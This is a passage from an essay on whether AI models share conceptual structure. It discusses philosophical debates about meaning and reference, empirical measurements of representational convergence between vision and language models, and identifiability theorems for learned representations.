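Churchland took the method as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore (1999) disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. They distinguish a neural space, whose axes are neurons, from a semantic space, whose axes are properties such as hardness. They compare matching states across networks of different sizes to explaining how a valve and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which they consider interesting but not necessarily related to meaning.

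Fodor and Lepore also describe two people who place rocks on the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. One also has a dimension for animacy and believes that rocks are much more animate than turtles. The two agree completely on the three shared dimensions, yet it would be odd to say that they have similar concepts of a rock. Laakso and Cottrell's measure could detect this difference if the test included turtles, because the distance between rocks and turtles would differ between the two spaces. But it would not determine how much two people can disagree about rocks and still share the concept, and Fodor and Lepore think nobody has a principled answer to that.

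They also doubt that similarity of meaning can replace sameness of meaning, however one measures it. Someone comatose on their deathbed is in a state similar to death but is not dead. A person who wants a diamond does not want a good imitation. This seems to me their most damaging point where goals are concerned. Even with an impressive correlation of 0.93 between a person's space and a robot's, the robot might still treat a cup of cold tea as close enough to what the person wanted.

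### When relations pick out one match

Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to pair because the same colour sample had produced both. Without that knowledge, distances do not always determine the pairing. If four concepts lie at the corners of a square, there are 24 ways to match them to the corners of another square of the same size. Eight of these keep every distance, because one can turn the square to any of four positions, with or without flipping it over.

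An irregular figure leaves no such choice. If we add a tea towel at (3,3) to the earlier cup (0,0), mug (1,0) and kettle (0,2), the six distances are all different: 1, 2, 2.24, 3.16, 3.61 and 4.24. In an unlabelled, rotated copy, the two points that are 1 apart must be the cup and the mug, and whichever of them is 2 from a third point must be the cup. That third point is the kettle, and the remaining point is the tea towel.

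*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) presents a program based on this idea, called ABSURDIST. It pairs every concept in one system with every concept in the other. Pairings strengthen each other when the similarities within the two systems match, and weaken each other when they include the same concept, until one set remains. Simulations showed that relations within each system could be enough to translate between them, and that outside information about some of the concepts combined well with these relations. Indiana University's *Making Comparisons* page on this research concludes that the two sources strengthen one another.

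Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested the idea in 2020 on concepts taken from real data. As Ramidi and Scharp describe the study, Roads and Love built one space from text, and others based on which things occur together in images and in audio. They scored each candidate matching between two spaces by how well the similarities in one correlated with those in the other. This score became a better guide to the right matching as the number of concepts grew, so larger systems were easier to align.

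Ramidi and Scharp also report figures from two related studies. Aho and colleagues simulated a child who knows some words and has to pair two new words with two new pictures, where guessing would be right half the time. The simulated child was right about 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known concepts, and about 90 per cent with 83. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. Ten categories can be matched between pictures and words in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all, and the best result was a perfect match. A classifier built on a faster version of the method correctly labelled 51.1 per cent of the pictures in a standard ten-category collection, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

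The ambiguity of the square therefore seems minor for everyday objects. But counting which things occur together in pictures requires pictures already divided into things, so people had done some sorting before the matching. These results also do not answer Putnam, because the two spaces would still match perfectly if someone permuted what the words and the pictures stand for in the same way.

### Causes, natural properties and charity

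An obvious reply to Putnam is that "cup" refers to cups because cups cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds more theory, since a permutation can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the others. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis objected that if causation ties "cup" to cups, it does so whether or not a theory mentions it.

Lewis seems right about this, but causes alone leave too many candidates for what a state means. Landau and Keren (2026) apply an argument of Fodor's to AI models in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. An internal state that responds to dogs also responds to the light that dogs reflect, and perhaps to a horse in poor light. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the causal link doesn't show whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Agreement between models doesn't help, since two models could confuse the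 same horses with dogs.

In one family of answers, a state represents whatever its function is to track, and that function depends on how the state came to guide successful behaviour. Early versions relied mainly on evolution, which would exclude AI models, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions that arise from learning and feedback. Suppose the robot's "cup" state sometimes responds to bowls, and the owner has corrected the robot each time it brought one. Responses to bowls then count as mistakes, and the state means "cup".

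Quigley and Maynard similarly require internal states to have been selected because they led to success. The usual method of giving meanings to logical symbols builds complex meanings exactly from simple ones, but it does not meet this requirement because no history of success connects the symbols to the world.

If the appeal to function works, what a state refers to does not depend on an interpreter's choice. But the appeal also weakens the second view, because the facts that settle the meaning include the robot's history and how the rest of its processing uses the state. Nobody could infer those facts from a table of distances between vectors. Landau and Keren therefore recommend tracing which parts of a model use a given state, and for what task.

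Causes and relations can also fix meaning together. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argued that it could not understand instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could build a space from its pictures and match it to the space of the islanders' words to find out what the words refer to. The camera is essential because it connects the space of pictures to the world, and the matching extends that connection to the space of words.

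Lewis's own solution was that some properties are more natural than others, whoever is describing them, and that this makes them better candidates for reference. Of the interpretations that fit how people use their words, the right one assigns the most natural properties. Holding tea is a far more natural property than its permuted version, which the mug has exactly when the cup holds tea.

It is hard to say what makes a property natural. Ramidi and Scharp recall Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which in their version applies to things that are green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a definition of "green" as contrived as our definition of "grue". Lewis therefore has to treat naturalness as a fact about the world that does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. Even then,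 being a cup may not be a very natural property, since what counts as a cup depends a lot on human hands and habits.

Donald Davidson attacked the idea that two systems could divide up the world so differently that no translation is possible. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that we would have no reason to regard something as a language if we could not translate any of it. Translation can partly fail, but we can recognise the failure only against a background of agreement. For example, to find that other people have strange beliefs about kettles, we must share enough beliefs with them to tell that they are talking about kettles.

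Davidson accepted that permuted schemes of reference would work equally well, and compared choosing among them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Neither scale is the real one, and converting between them loses no information about temperature. On this account, an interpreter is still necessary, but the choice among equally good interpretations matters no more than the choice of axes in geodesy. His argument assumes a speaker whose beliefs are mostly true, and it is unclear whether it extends to a vector in the middle of a network, which is not an assertion.

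### Agreement without Plato

Ramidi and Scharp accept the evidence that models converge, but deny that it shows models approaching the fundamental nature of reality. The word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters, yet there are no dragons for these representations to converge on. Huh's derivation treats every text or picture as an observation of some event, but Ramidi and Scharp point out that much writing isn't an observation of anything.

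Ramidi and Scharp also use an experiment of John Locke's. Someone keeps one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both into water at room temperature. It feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. "Hot" therefore seems to describe the perceiver as well as the water, though models could agree perfectly on where to place the word. Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that models share structure because people experience certain things together, and this shapes the texts and pictures people make.

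The dragon example is strong evidence against the claim that models represent fundamental reality. Landau and Keren also describe a more modest reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data. The example is weaker evidence against this reading because dragon stories are part of what produced the data.

*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts both the evidence of convergence and the mathematics that Huh and colleagues use to describe it. According to the paper, that mathematics describes only relations and does not require Plato's world of ideal objects. The paper instead draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the things we call by one name may share only overlapping resemblances, as members of a family do. On this view, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and human practice, within physical limits,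 links words to what people see. Because practices change, the shared geometry reflects them only at a particular time. If so, coordinates recovered from today's models would need a date, and might become inaccurate if people came to use cups differently.

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that capable models converge on the geometry of language, whatever kind of input they learn from. The evidence includes tests of 58 models, in which the match between language and other kinds of input was lopsided toward language. If the hypothesis is right, the shared structure contains human categories from the start. That would make it easier to describe models in human terms, but it would give little reason to expect the same structure in a system that had learned without any human language, pictures or labels.

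## What different models turn out to share

People who disagree about what shared structure means still assume that models share a good deal of it. Researchers have tried to measure how much, mostly by comparing image models with text models, and their results depend heavily on what they count as agreement.

### Shared neighbours and shared similarities

One common measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Researchers give the same n items to models A and B. For each item i they list the k items closest to it in A, written N_A(i), and the k closest in B, written N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

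overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose model A has the cup at (0,0), the mug at (1,0), the kettle at (0,2) and the tea towel at (3,3), and model B has the same layout with every first coordinate multiplied by 1.5. With k = 1, the cup's nearest neighbour is the mug in both models, and the cup is the nearest neighbour of both the mug and the kettle. The tea towel's nearest neighbour is the kettle in A but the mug in B. Three of the four nearest neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.75. The increase in the distance from cup to mug, from 1 to 1.5, doesn't affect the score because they are still each other's nearest neighbours.

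Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also uses the sizes of the similarities between items. For each model, researchers subtract the average vector from every item's vector, then make a table of the dot products between all pairs of items. CKA measures how close the two models' tables are to being proportional. It multiplies matching cells, adds up the results and divides by the overall size of each table. The score is 1 if the tables are exactly proportional. Rotating a model's space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score, but stretching one axis does.

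### The 2024 measurement

Huh, Cheung and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions to test their idea that capable models converge (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2024). The vision models received only the pictures and the language models only the captions. Huh and colleagues computed the overlap with k = 10 for pairs of layers, one from each model, and reported the highest score.

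Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that on average between one and two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. By chance, about one neighbour in a hundred would match. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

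They first tried CKA, which counts the similarity of every pair of items, and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They prefer to compare nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how similar a model makes an orange and Bill Gates. That reason is sensible, but they settled on this measure after another had given a less favourable result.

A separate comparison of 78 vision models supported the same conclusion. In models that did well on many tasks, each image had similar neighbours, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. Longer captions also increased the agreement between representations of text and images.

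### How size inflates the score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when their representations have nothing in common.

Part of the problem is width, the number of entries in a model's vectors. Suppose two models produce only random numbers. Over n items, each entry in one model will still correlate slightly with each entry in the other, and the squared correlation will average about 1/(n − 1). CKA in effect adds up these squares, which cannot cancel because none is negative. If the models have d₁ and d₂ entries, the total is about d₁d₂/(n − 1). CKA then divides by the size of each model's own table, and the score produced by chance alone grows roughly as d/n, the width divided by the number of items. In the comparison of pictures and captions, that ratio ranged from 0.19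 to 8.

Neighbour overlap has a much smaller baseline. For unrelated models of any width, it is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Depth inflates both measures. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the best of 768 chance scores will be higher than the best of 50. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width add up.

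Gröger and colleagues remove both by shuffling. They keep one model's vectors in place and reassign the other's at random, so that a photograph of a kettle might end up with a caption about a cathedral. They use the same shuffle for every layer, search all pairs of layers for the best score exactly as in the real analysis, and repeat this many times. If c is the level that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed, the corrected score is

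(observed − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. An observed CKA of 0.6 would shrink to 0.2 if c were 0.5. An overlap of 0.16 would hardly change if c were 0.02.

On the original pictures, captions and kinds of model, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but left the correlation for neighbour overlap near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to items close to each other, and it showed no agreement after correction. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours or on the overall layout. The correlation of 0.45 still leaves some trend in CKA, although they found no systematic growth with model size.

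### Fifteen million pictures

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours among a million and then 15 million others. They compared a vision model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLLaMA. The overlap between the two models' sets of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in the largest. The overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

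When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed about the same at every collection size. That 1% is about ten items in a collection of 1,024 and 150,000 in a collection of 15 million.

Both results can be true. The small collection might contain a dozen pictures of things to drink from. If both models group these together, their lists of the ten closest matches will overlap because there are few other candidates. The large collection might contain thousands of teacups. For one of them, the vision model's closest matches could be cups seen from the same angle on a similar saucer, while the language model's could be captions that mention the same pottery. Both lists are reasonable, but they may have no items in common, even though the models would still agree on roughly which 150,000 items are crockery.

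Two models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two vision models, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding candidates does not necessarily make the score collapse. The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues accept this, but argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a tiny overlap, even one well above chance, indicates partial agreement and not convergence.

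To test whether the captions were limiting agreement, they had another model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet's thousand classes. Agreement between language and vision models rose with the length of the description but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. The language models agreed closely with one another throughout, so the descriptions contained detail that these models represented consistently, but they arranged it differently from the detail in the vision models.

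The size of the gap varied with the measure. In CKA, which the broadest differences dominate, agreement between text and vision models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement among vision models. When Koepke and colleagues ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each model and correlated the rankings, the figure was only 51 to 58 per cent, but it rose to 77 to 85 per cent when they ranked only pairs within the same class. If the models differed only in fine detail, we would expect the within-class figure to be the lowest. So "shared categories, separate details" is a fair summary of the neighbour results, but it doesn't fully describe the distances.

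All of this assumes one caption per picture, but a photograph of a kettle could have many accurate captions. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset in which one part has 11 generated captions for each picture and another has 12 generated pictures for each text. If the kettle photograph has 11 captions, the nearest neighbours of each caption are probably the other ten. The photograph has no duplicates, so its nearest neighbours are photographs of other things. The overlap fell as they added captions, even for the nearest hundredth and even when any caption of the right picture counted as a match.

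Koepke and colleagues regard this drop as a limitation of the measure rather than evidence that the models differ. The standard score cannot distinguish disagreement from one side being more crowded than the other, and a version that adapts the number of neighbours to the crowding stayed stable. The drop still means that the 2024 measurement benefited from using one-to-one pairs.

They also used 55 language models to check whether agreement with vision models has kept growing. Among recent models that beat the strongest one in the 2024 study, agreement with DINOv2 no longer follows the earlier linear trend and levels off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rise. The trend partly continues with two measures of ability closer to plain text prediction. The vision models were the same throughout, so better ones might raise the limit.

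### Links and lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on amounts. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that this changes two things at once. If the first measure shows convergence and the second does not, the cause could be the scale or the use of amounts. They therefore filled in all four combinations:

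| | Which items are linked | Links, weighted by agreement on length |
|---|---|---|
| Local | neighbour overlap | neighbour overlap with distances |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap with distances |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. Building one starts with the shortest link and repeatedly adds the next shortest, skipping any that would join items already connected. In model A of the kitchen, the tree links cup to mug, cup to kettle, and kettle to tea towel. The tree in the stretched model B links the tea towel to the mug instead of the kettle. The two trees share two of their three links, so their overlap is 2/3. Link lengths determine which links belong to each tree but don't otherwise affect the score.

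To bring lengths in, You and colleagues put both models' distances on a common scale and give each shared link a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two models. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

You et al. applied this to the same 1,024 pictures and captions, using 204 pairs of models and the shuffling correction. When they ignored lengths, all 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain, both locally and globally, and larger models generally agreed more. The table shows how much of that agreement remained, on average, when they included lengths.

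| Test | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues note that the scores were bound to fall as the test became stricter. But the scores also grew less with model size, at both scales, which is more informative. Larger models agree better on which items belong together, but their agreement on how far apart the items are improves much less. The result was similar with another distance measure and with videos instead of pictures.

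The models' distances could still be related despite these figures, since discrepancies of 10 or 20 per cent on the shared links would be enough to produce scores like those in the first rows. How large an error that is depends on how much the distances vary. In spaces with many dimensions, distances tend to be similar, so 10 per cent might be most of the difference between a close neighbour and a distant one.

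It is also unclear how global the spanning tree is. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. In the kitchen example, they make up all of it. The near-perfect rank correlation between local and global overlap across the 204 pairs (0.968) is therefore unsurprising. The result does show that agreement extends beyond separate neighbourhoods to how they join up, but it provides little evidence on whether two models place crockery and cathedrals in the same relation to each other. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure and that others might behave differently.

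### Three meanings of "local"

Much of the apparent conflict between these papers comes from different uses of the word "local". Gröger and colleagues call a comparison local if it uses only each item's nearest neighbours, such as the nearest ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues object that ten out of 1,024 is about 1%, and that the nearest 1% of a realistic collection covers an entire category. On their reading, the local agreement that survived Gröger's correction is the same broad overlap that CKA detects, and truly local agreement would have to hold for much less than 1% of the collection.

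You et al. also use ten neighbours but deny that locality explains the result. They think neighbour overlap survived because it compares the identities of items, and that it would have survived at a global scale too.

The measurements are compatible. With about a thousand items, models of pictures and models of text agree on many of the links but much less on their lengths. With millions of items, they no longer agree on most of the close links either. The study by You and colleagues used no more than 1,024 pictures and captions, so Koepke's objection applies to their findings as well as to Gröger's. Researchers still dispute whether this agreement is an early stage that will become more detailed as models improve. Agreement has levelled off among recent language models, which counts against this, but only for the vision models that Koepke's team tested.

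### Agreement before a decision

Two language models take the same kind of input, so their representations should be more alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first use the model's internal state to predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be right. The average similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

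Usama and Chang interpret this as the models agreeing about the problem and then disagreeing about how to solve it. But the models' late states might diverge even if they had reasoned similarly, because the last layers prepare the next piece of text and the models divide text into pieces differently. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep drop.

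They also found that the models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are only a few correct ways to do a calculation. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). These are uncorrected CKA scores on at most 800 items, so some of the similarity could have arisen by chance because the networks are wide. But both comparisons came out in the same order when measured by neighbour overlap, which width affects much less. Some of what models share therefore seems to come from their common design rather than from anything they have learned about the world.

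Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the structure they share. A classifier trained to recognise correct answers from one model's internal states was right 66 per cent of the time on other models, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the part of the state that the classifier relied on, 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers changed. Coordinates recovered from shared structure could therefore describe how several models represent the meaning of a request for tea without describing what causes each model to act on it.

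### Galaxies and molecules

In most of these studies, researchers can only compare models with each other, because nobody has an independent measure of how similar a cup is to a kettle. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes galaxies as a test case because the physical sciences do have accepted quantities. Different instruments record different things about a galaxy, and astronomers can reconcile them in one physical account of its stars, gas, dust and motion. Researchers can use that account to check whether models are converging on physics or only on each other.

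*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. Agreement between these two kinds was higher than the best score between language and vision models in 2024. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model. For small molecules, a local and a global measure of similarity gave much the same ranking of which models were alike, which was not the case for pictures and captions.

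This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recover common coordinates. Huh and colleagues expected models to converge fully when their inputs contain the same information, and strings and atomic positions contain nearly the same information about small molecules close to their resting shape. But accuracy did not guarantee similar representations, since the model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well and was still unlike the other good models.

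On materials similar to those in the training data, models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design. On large molecules unlike most of that data, nearly all the models made poor predictions, and their representations contained almost the same information and lacked important features. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse caused by the models' designs. The language models were likewise more similar to one another on problems they failed.

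The study used the accepted physical quantities to decide which models were accurate, but it did not test whether distances inside a model match any physical difference between molecules. Two models could agree perfectly with each other and predict energies well even if the distances between molecules in both matched nothing a chemist measures.

### What a coordinate system would still need

Shared neighbours are enough for many purposes, such as searching for pictures by description, but a shared coordinate system also requires the models' distances to be in proportion. The formula geodesists use to convert between coordinate systems multiplies every distance on Earth by the same factor, λ. If one model puts the mug 10 per cent further from the cup than another does, and the kettle 10 per cent nearer, no single factor will convert between them, even if each object has the same neighbours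 in both models.

Goals often depend on how similar two things are. If a user asks for a cup and none is clean, a robot has to judge whether a mug or a bowl is close enough. Two models that agree on each concept's nearest neighbours could both rank the mug first and still disagree about whether the bowl is acceptable.

Even in the most favourable case, Dar's rotation between text models, the translated vectors were only moderately close to their true counterparts. Models that take the same kind of input probably have enough in common to support approximate coordinates. Between text models and image models, the evidence supports shared broad categories and little else.

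Neighbours and distances are related, however. If two models ranked all the distances between a dense enough set of items in the same order, the distances themselves would be nearly the same, apart from overall scale. A collection of a thousand items is not dense enough to decide the question. The ImageNet rankings come closest to the right test, but they cover one collection of pictures and one main vision model.

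A decisive test would combine the methods of all three critical papers. Researchers would use several models to fix a common set of coordinates, allowing each model only a rotation, a shift and one change of scale. They would then add a new model, fit its rotation on a few thousand items, and predict its distances between millions of others. Shuffled pairs would give the baseline for the prediction errors, and two models of the same kind would give the lowest errors to expect. If the errors between text and picture models fell towards that lower limit as both kinds improved, the recovered coordinates would have a real metric. If the errors levelled off well above it, as Koepke's results for recent language models suggest they might, what text and picture models share would be closer to a list of categories than to a coordinate system.

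## How far training determines a representation

Measurements can show how much today's models agree, but not whether the next model must agree with them. This is a question of identifiability, which has exact answers for a few common kinds of model.

### The free axes of a next-word model

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. In its last step it has a vector f(x) for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the word's score, and the scores give the probabilities:

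p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(w)), where the sum runs over every word w

Suppose the text is "She boiled the kettle and made a cup of", and the vocabulary has only three words. A second model stores the text and the words differently:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Text so far | (2, 1) | (6, 1) |
| "tea" | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| "coffee" | (1, 0) | (1/3, 0) |
| "soup" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
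| Scores | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Probabilities | 67%, 24%, 9% | 67%, 24%, 9% |

The second model stretches the first axis threefold for texts and shrinks it threefold for words, and the two changes cancel. The same works for any invertible matrix A. If we replace f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, the scores become

(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g

Training rewards a model only for its predictions, so no amount of text can favour one version over the other.

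This freedom includes changes that distort distances, such as the stretch that made the kettle the cup's nearest neighbour. Two language models could therefore make identical predictions but place different texts near each other. When real text models do place the same texts near each other, something besides their predictions, such as similar designs or training methods, must be contributing. The allowed changes do preserve straight lines and flat boundaries. If two models make identical predictions and a flat boundary separates texts about hot drinks from all others in one, a flat boundary separates the same texts in the other.

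### When nothing else is free

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under a fairly mild condition this linear freedom is the only freedom. The proof starts from the ratio of two words' probabilities, in which the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

ln [p(tea | x) / p(coffee | x)] = f(x)·(g(tea) − g(coffee))

The left side depends only on the predictions. In the example, it is 1 for tea against coffee and −1 for soup against coffee. In the first model, the corresponding differences between word vectors are (0, 1) and (−1, 1). If f(x) is (a, b), then b = 1 and −a + b = −1, so f(x) must be (2, 1). In the second model, the differences are (0, 1) and (−1/3, 1), so with the same two values on the left side, f(x) must be (6, 1).

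With M dimensions we need M such pairs of words. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the M differences, so that Lᵀf(x) lists the log ratios. A second model with the same predictions has the same list, so

L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and therefore f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x)

One matrix thus converts the vector of every text. For the two models above it is the threefold stretch.

The condition, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, is that the word differences point in M independent directions, since otherwise L has no inverse. This requires at least M + 1 words, a number that language models easily exceed. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and its smallest version uses vectors of 768 numbers.

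Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much closer to being linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers were. This agrees with the theorem, which covers only the last layer because no other layer's vector affects the predictions through a simple dot product. The theorem assumes that the models make identical predictions, which these four do not, so the test shows that the conclusion roughly holds even when that condition is not met.

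Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, analysed models without diversity and models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose every word vector has the same third entry. The third entry of a text's vector then adds the same amount to every score, so it can take any value without changing the probabilities. The parts of f and g that do affect the probabilities are still fixed up to an invertible linear map. Any two models with the same predictions also have the same number of dimensions in those parts, even if their vectors differ in total dimensions.

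Marconato and colleagues used this to explain a familiar regularity. In many language models, the arrow from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the arrow from "lucky" to "luckiest". They show that two such arrows are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when

ln [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β ln [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every text x and some fixed number β. This is a condition on predictions alone. Either every model that makes those predictions has the parallel arrows or none does, which is where the paper gets its title. Their theorem gives a similar result for some of the flat boundaries that researchers fit inside models, such as one that separates English texts from others.

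The parallels in published pictures of word vectors seem to hold in the whole space, where the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the chosen number of dimensions, the architecture or the training algorithm narrows the set of solutions further. They also point out that the theorem assumes a perfect fit, which is impossible in principle because a model of this form gives every sequence of words some probability, while many sequences never occur in real text.

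### Factors that data alone cannot single out

These theorems relate one model to another. They don't establish whether a model has separated the factors that produced its data, and the classic results on that question are discouraging.

Suppose the cups in a set of photographs vary only in size and darkness of glaze, which are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If we plot size on one axis and darkness on the other, the cups form a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, "size plus darkness" and "darkness minus size", which are also independent and follow bell curves. Both descriptions account for the photographs equally well, so photographs alone give a learner no reason to prefer size and darkness.

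If the data are linear mixtures of independent factors that do not follow bell curves, a standard method can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that non-linear mixtures have infinitely many solutions unless one adds assumptions. A flexible network can transform two factors into bell curves, rotate the pair, and transform the results back, which produces different factors that are also independent and fit the data equally well. Twenty years later, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks meant to "disentangle" such factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated ones without labels.

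Later work avoided the impossibility by adding information, such as the order in which observations arrive. Roeder and colleagues built on that work. Their theorem shows only that if two language models make the same predictions, their representations are the same up to a linear map. It does not show that those representations correspond to size and darkness.

### Nearly equal predictions

No two trained models make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether models with nearly equal predictions also have nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they do not always, at least when closeness is measured in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

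We can follow their construction with two classifiers that sort photographs into four categories. Each category has a vector of length ρ, and each photograph has a vector of length 1 that points the same way as its category's. The classifiers place the categories in a different order:

| Direction | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | cup | cup |
| (0, 1) | mug | kettle |
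| (−1, 0) | kettle | mug |
| (0, −1) | tea towel | tea towel |

When ρ is 3, both classifiers give "cup" a probability of 91 per cent for a photograph of a cup. The first gives "mug" 4.5 per cent and "kettle" 0.2 per cent, and the second gives the reverse. When ρ is 10, both give "cup" more than 99.99 per cent, and their probabilities for any label differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. As ρ grows, the divergence approaches zero.

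The photographs' vectors have not moved, however, and no linear map can turn the first classifier's arrangement into the second's. The cup and kettle vectors are exact opposites in the first classifier and at right angles in the second, and opposites stay opposite under any linear map. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of classifiers like this and raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two representations after the best linear alignment stayed at about 0.001.

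They also found the effect in trained networks. They trained the same image classifier more than once on ten categories of picture, using vectors of only two numbers. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses, though the two runs performed almost equally well. This illustrates the mechanism but does not closely match the theorem's conditions, since the divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is not small. Placing ten categories in a plane also forces some of them to be neighbours whether or not they are alike. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks gave more similar representations.

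Nielsen and colleagues also give a stricter measure of how close two models' predictions are, under which close predictions do guarantee similar representations. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million counts heavily even though both probabilities are negligible. If two models are within ε on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means the representations have nothing in common. For a model with a thousand dimensions, this bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is below 0.0005. Even for the two-dimensional image classifiers, ε was too large for the bound to be informative.

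The layout of a representation therefore depends partly on how a model ranks answers to which it gives almost no probability, and training hardly affects that ranking. (Text may constrain models more than picture labels do, since a word that is very unlikely after one sentence is likely after another.) But both classifiers in the example group the cups together and apart from everything else. They have the same four categories and differ only in how the categories are arranged.

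### Encoders that agree up to a rotation

A recent theorem establishes much stronger agreement between models that learn from entirely different kinds of data. It applies to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are trained to give similar vectors to two related inputs, called a positive pair, such as two photographs of the same kitchen. Training also includes a term that keeps the vectors spread out, because otherwise the network could give every input the same vector.

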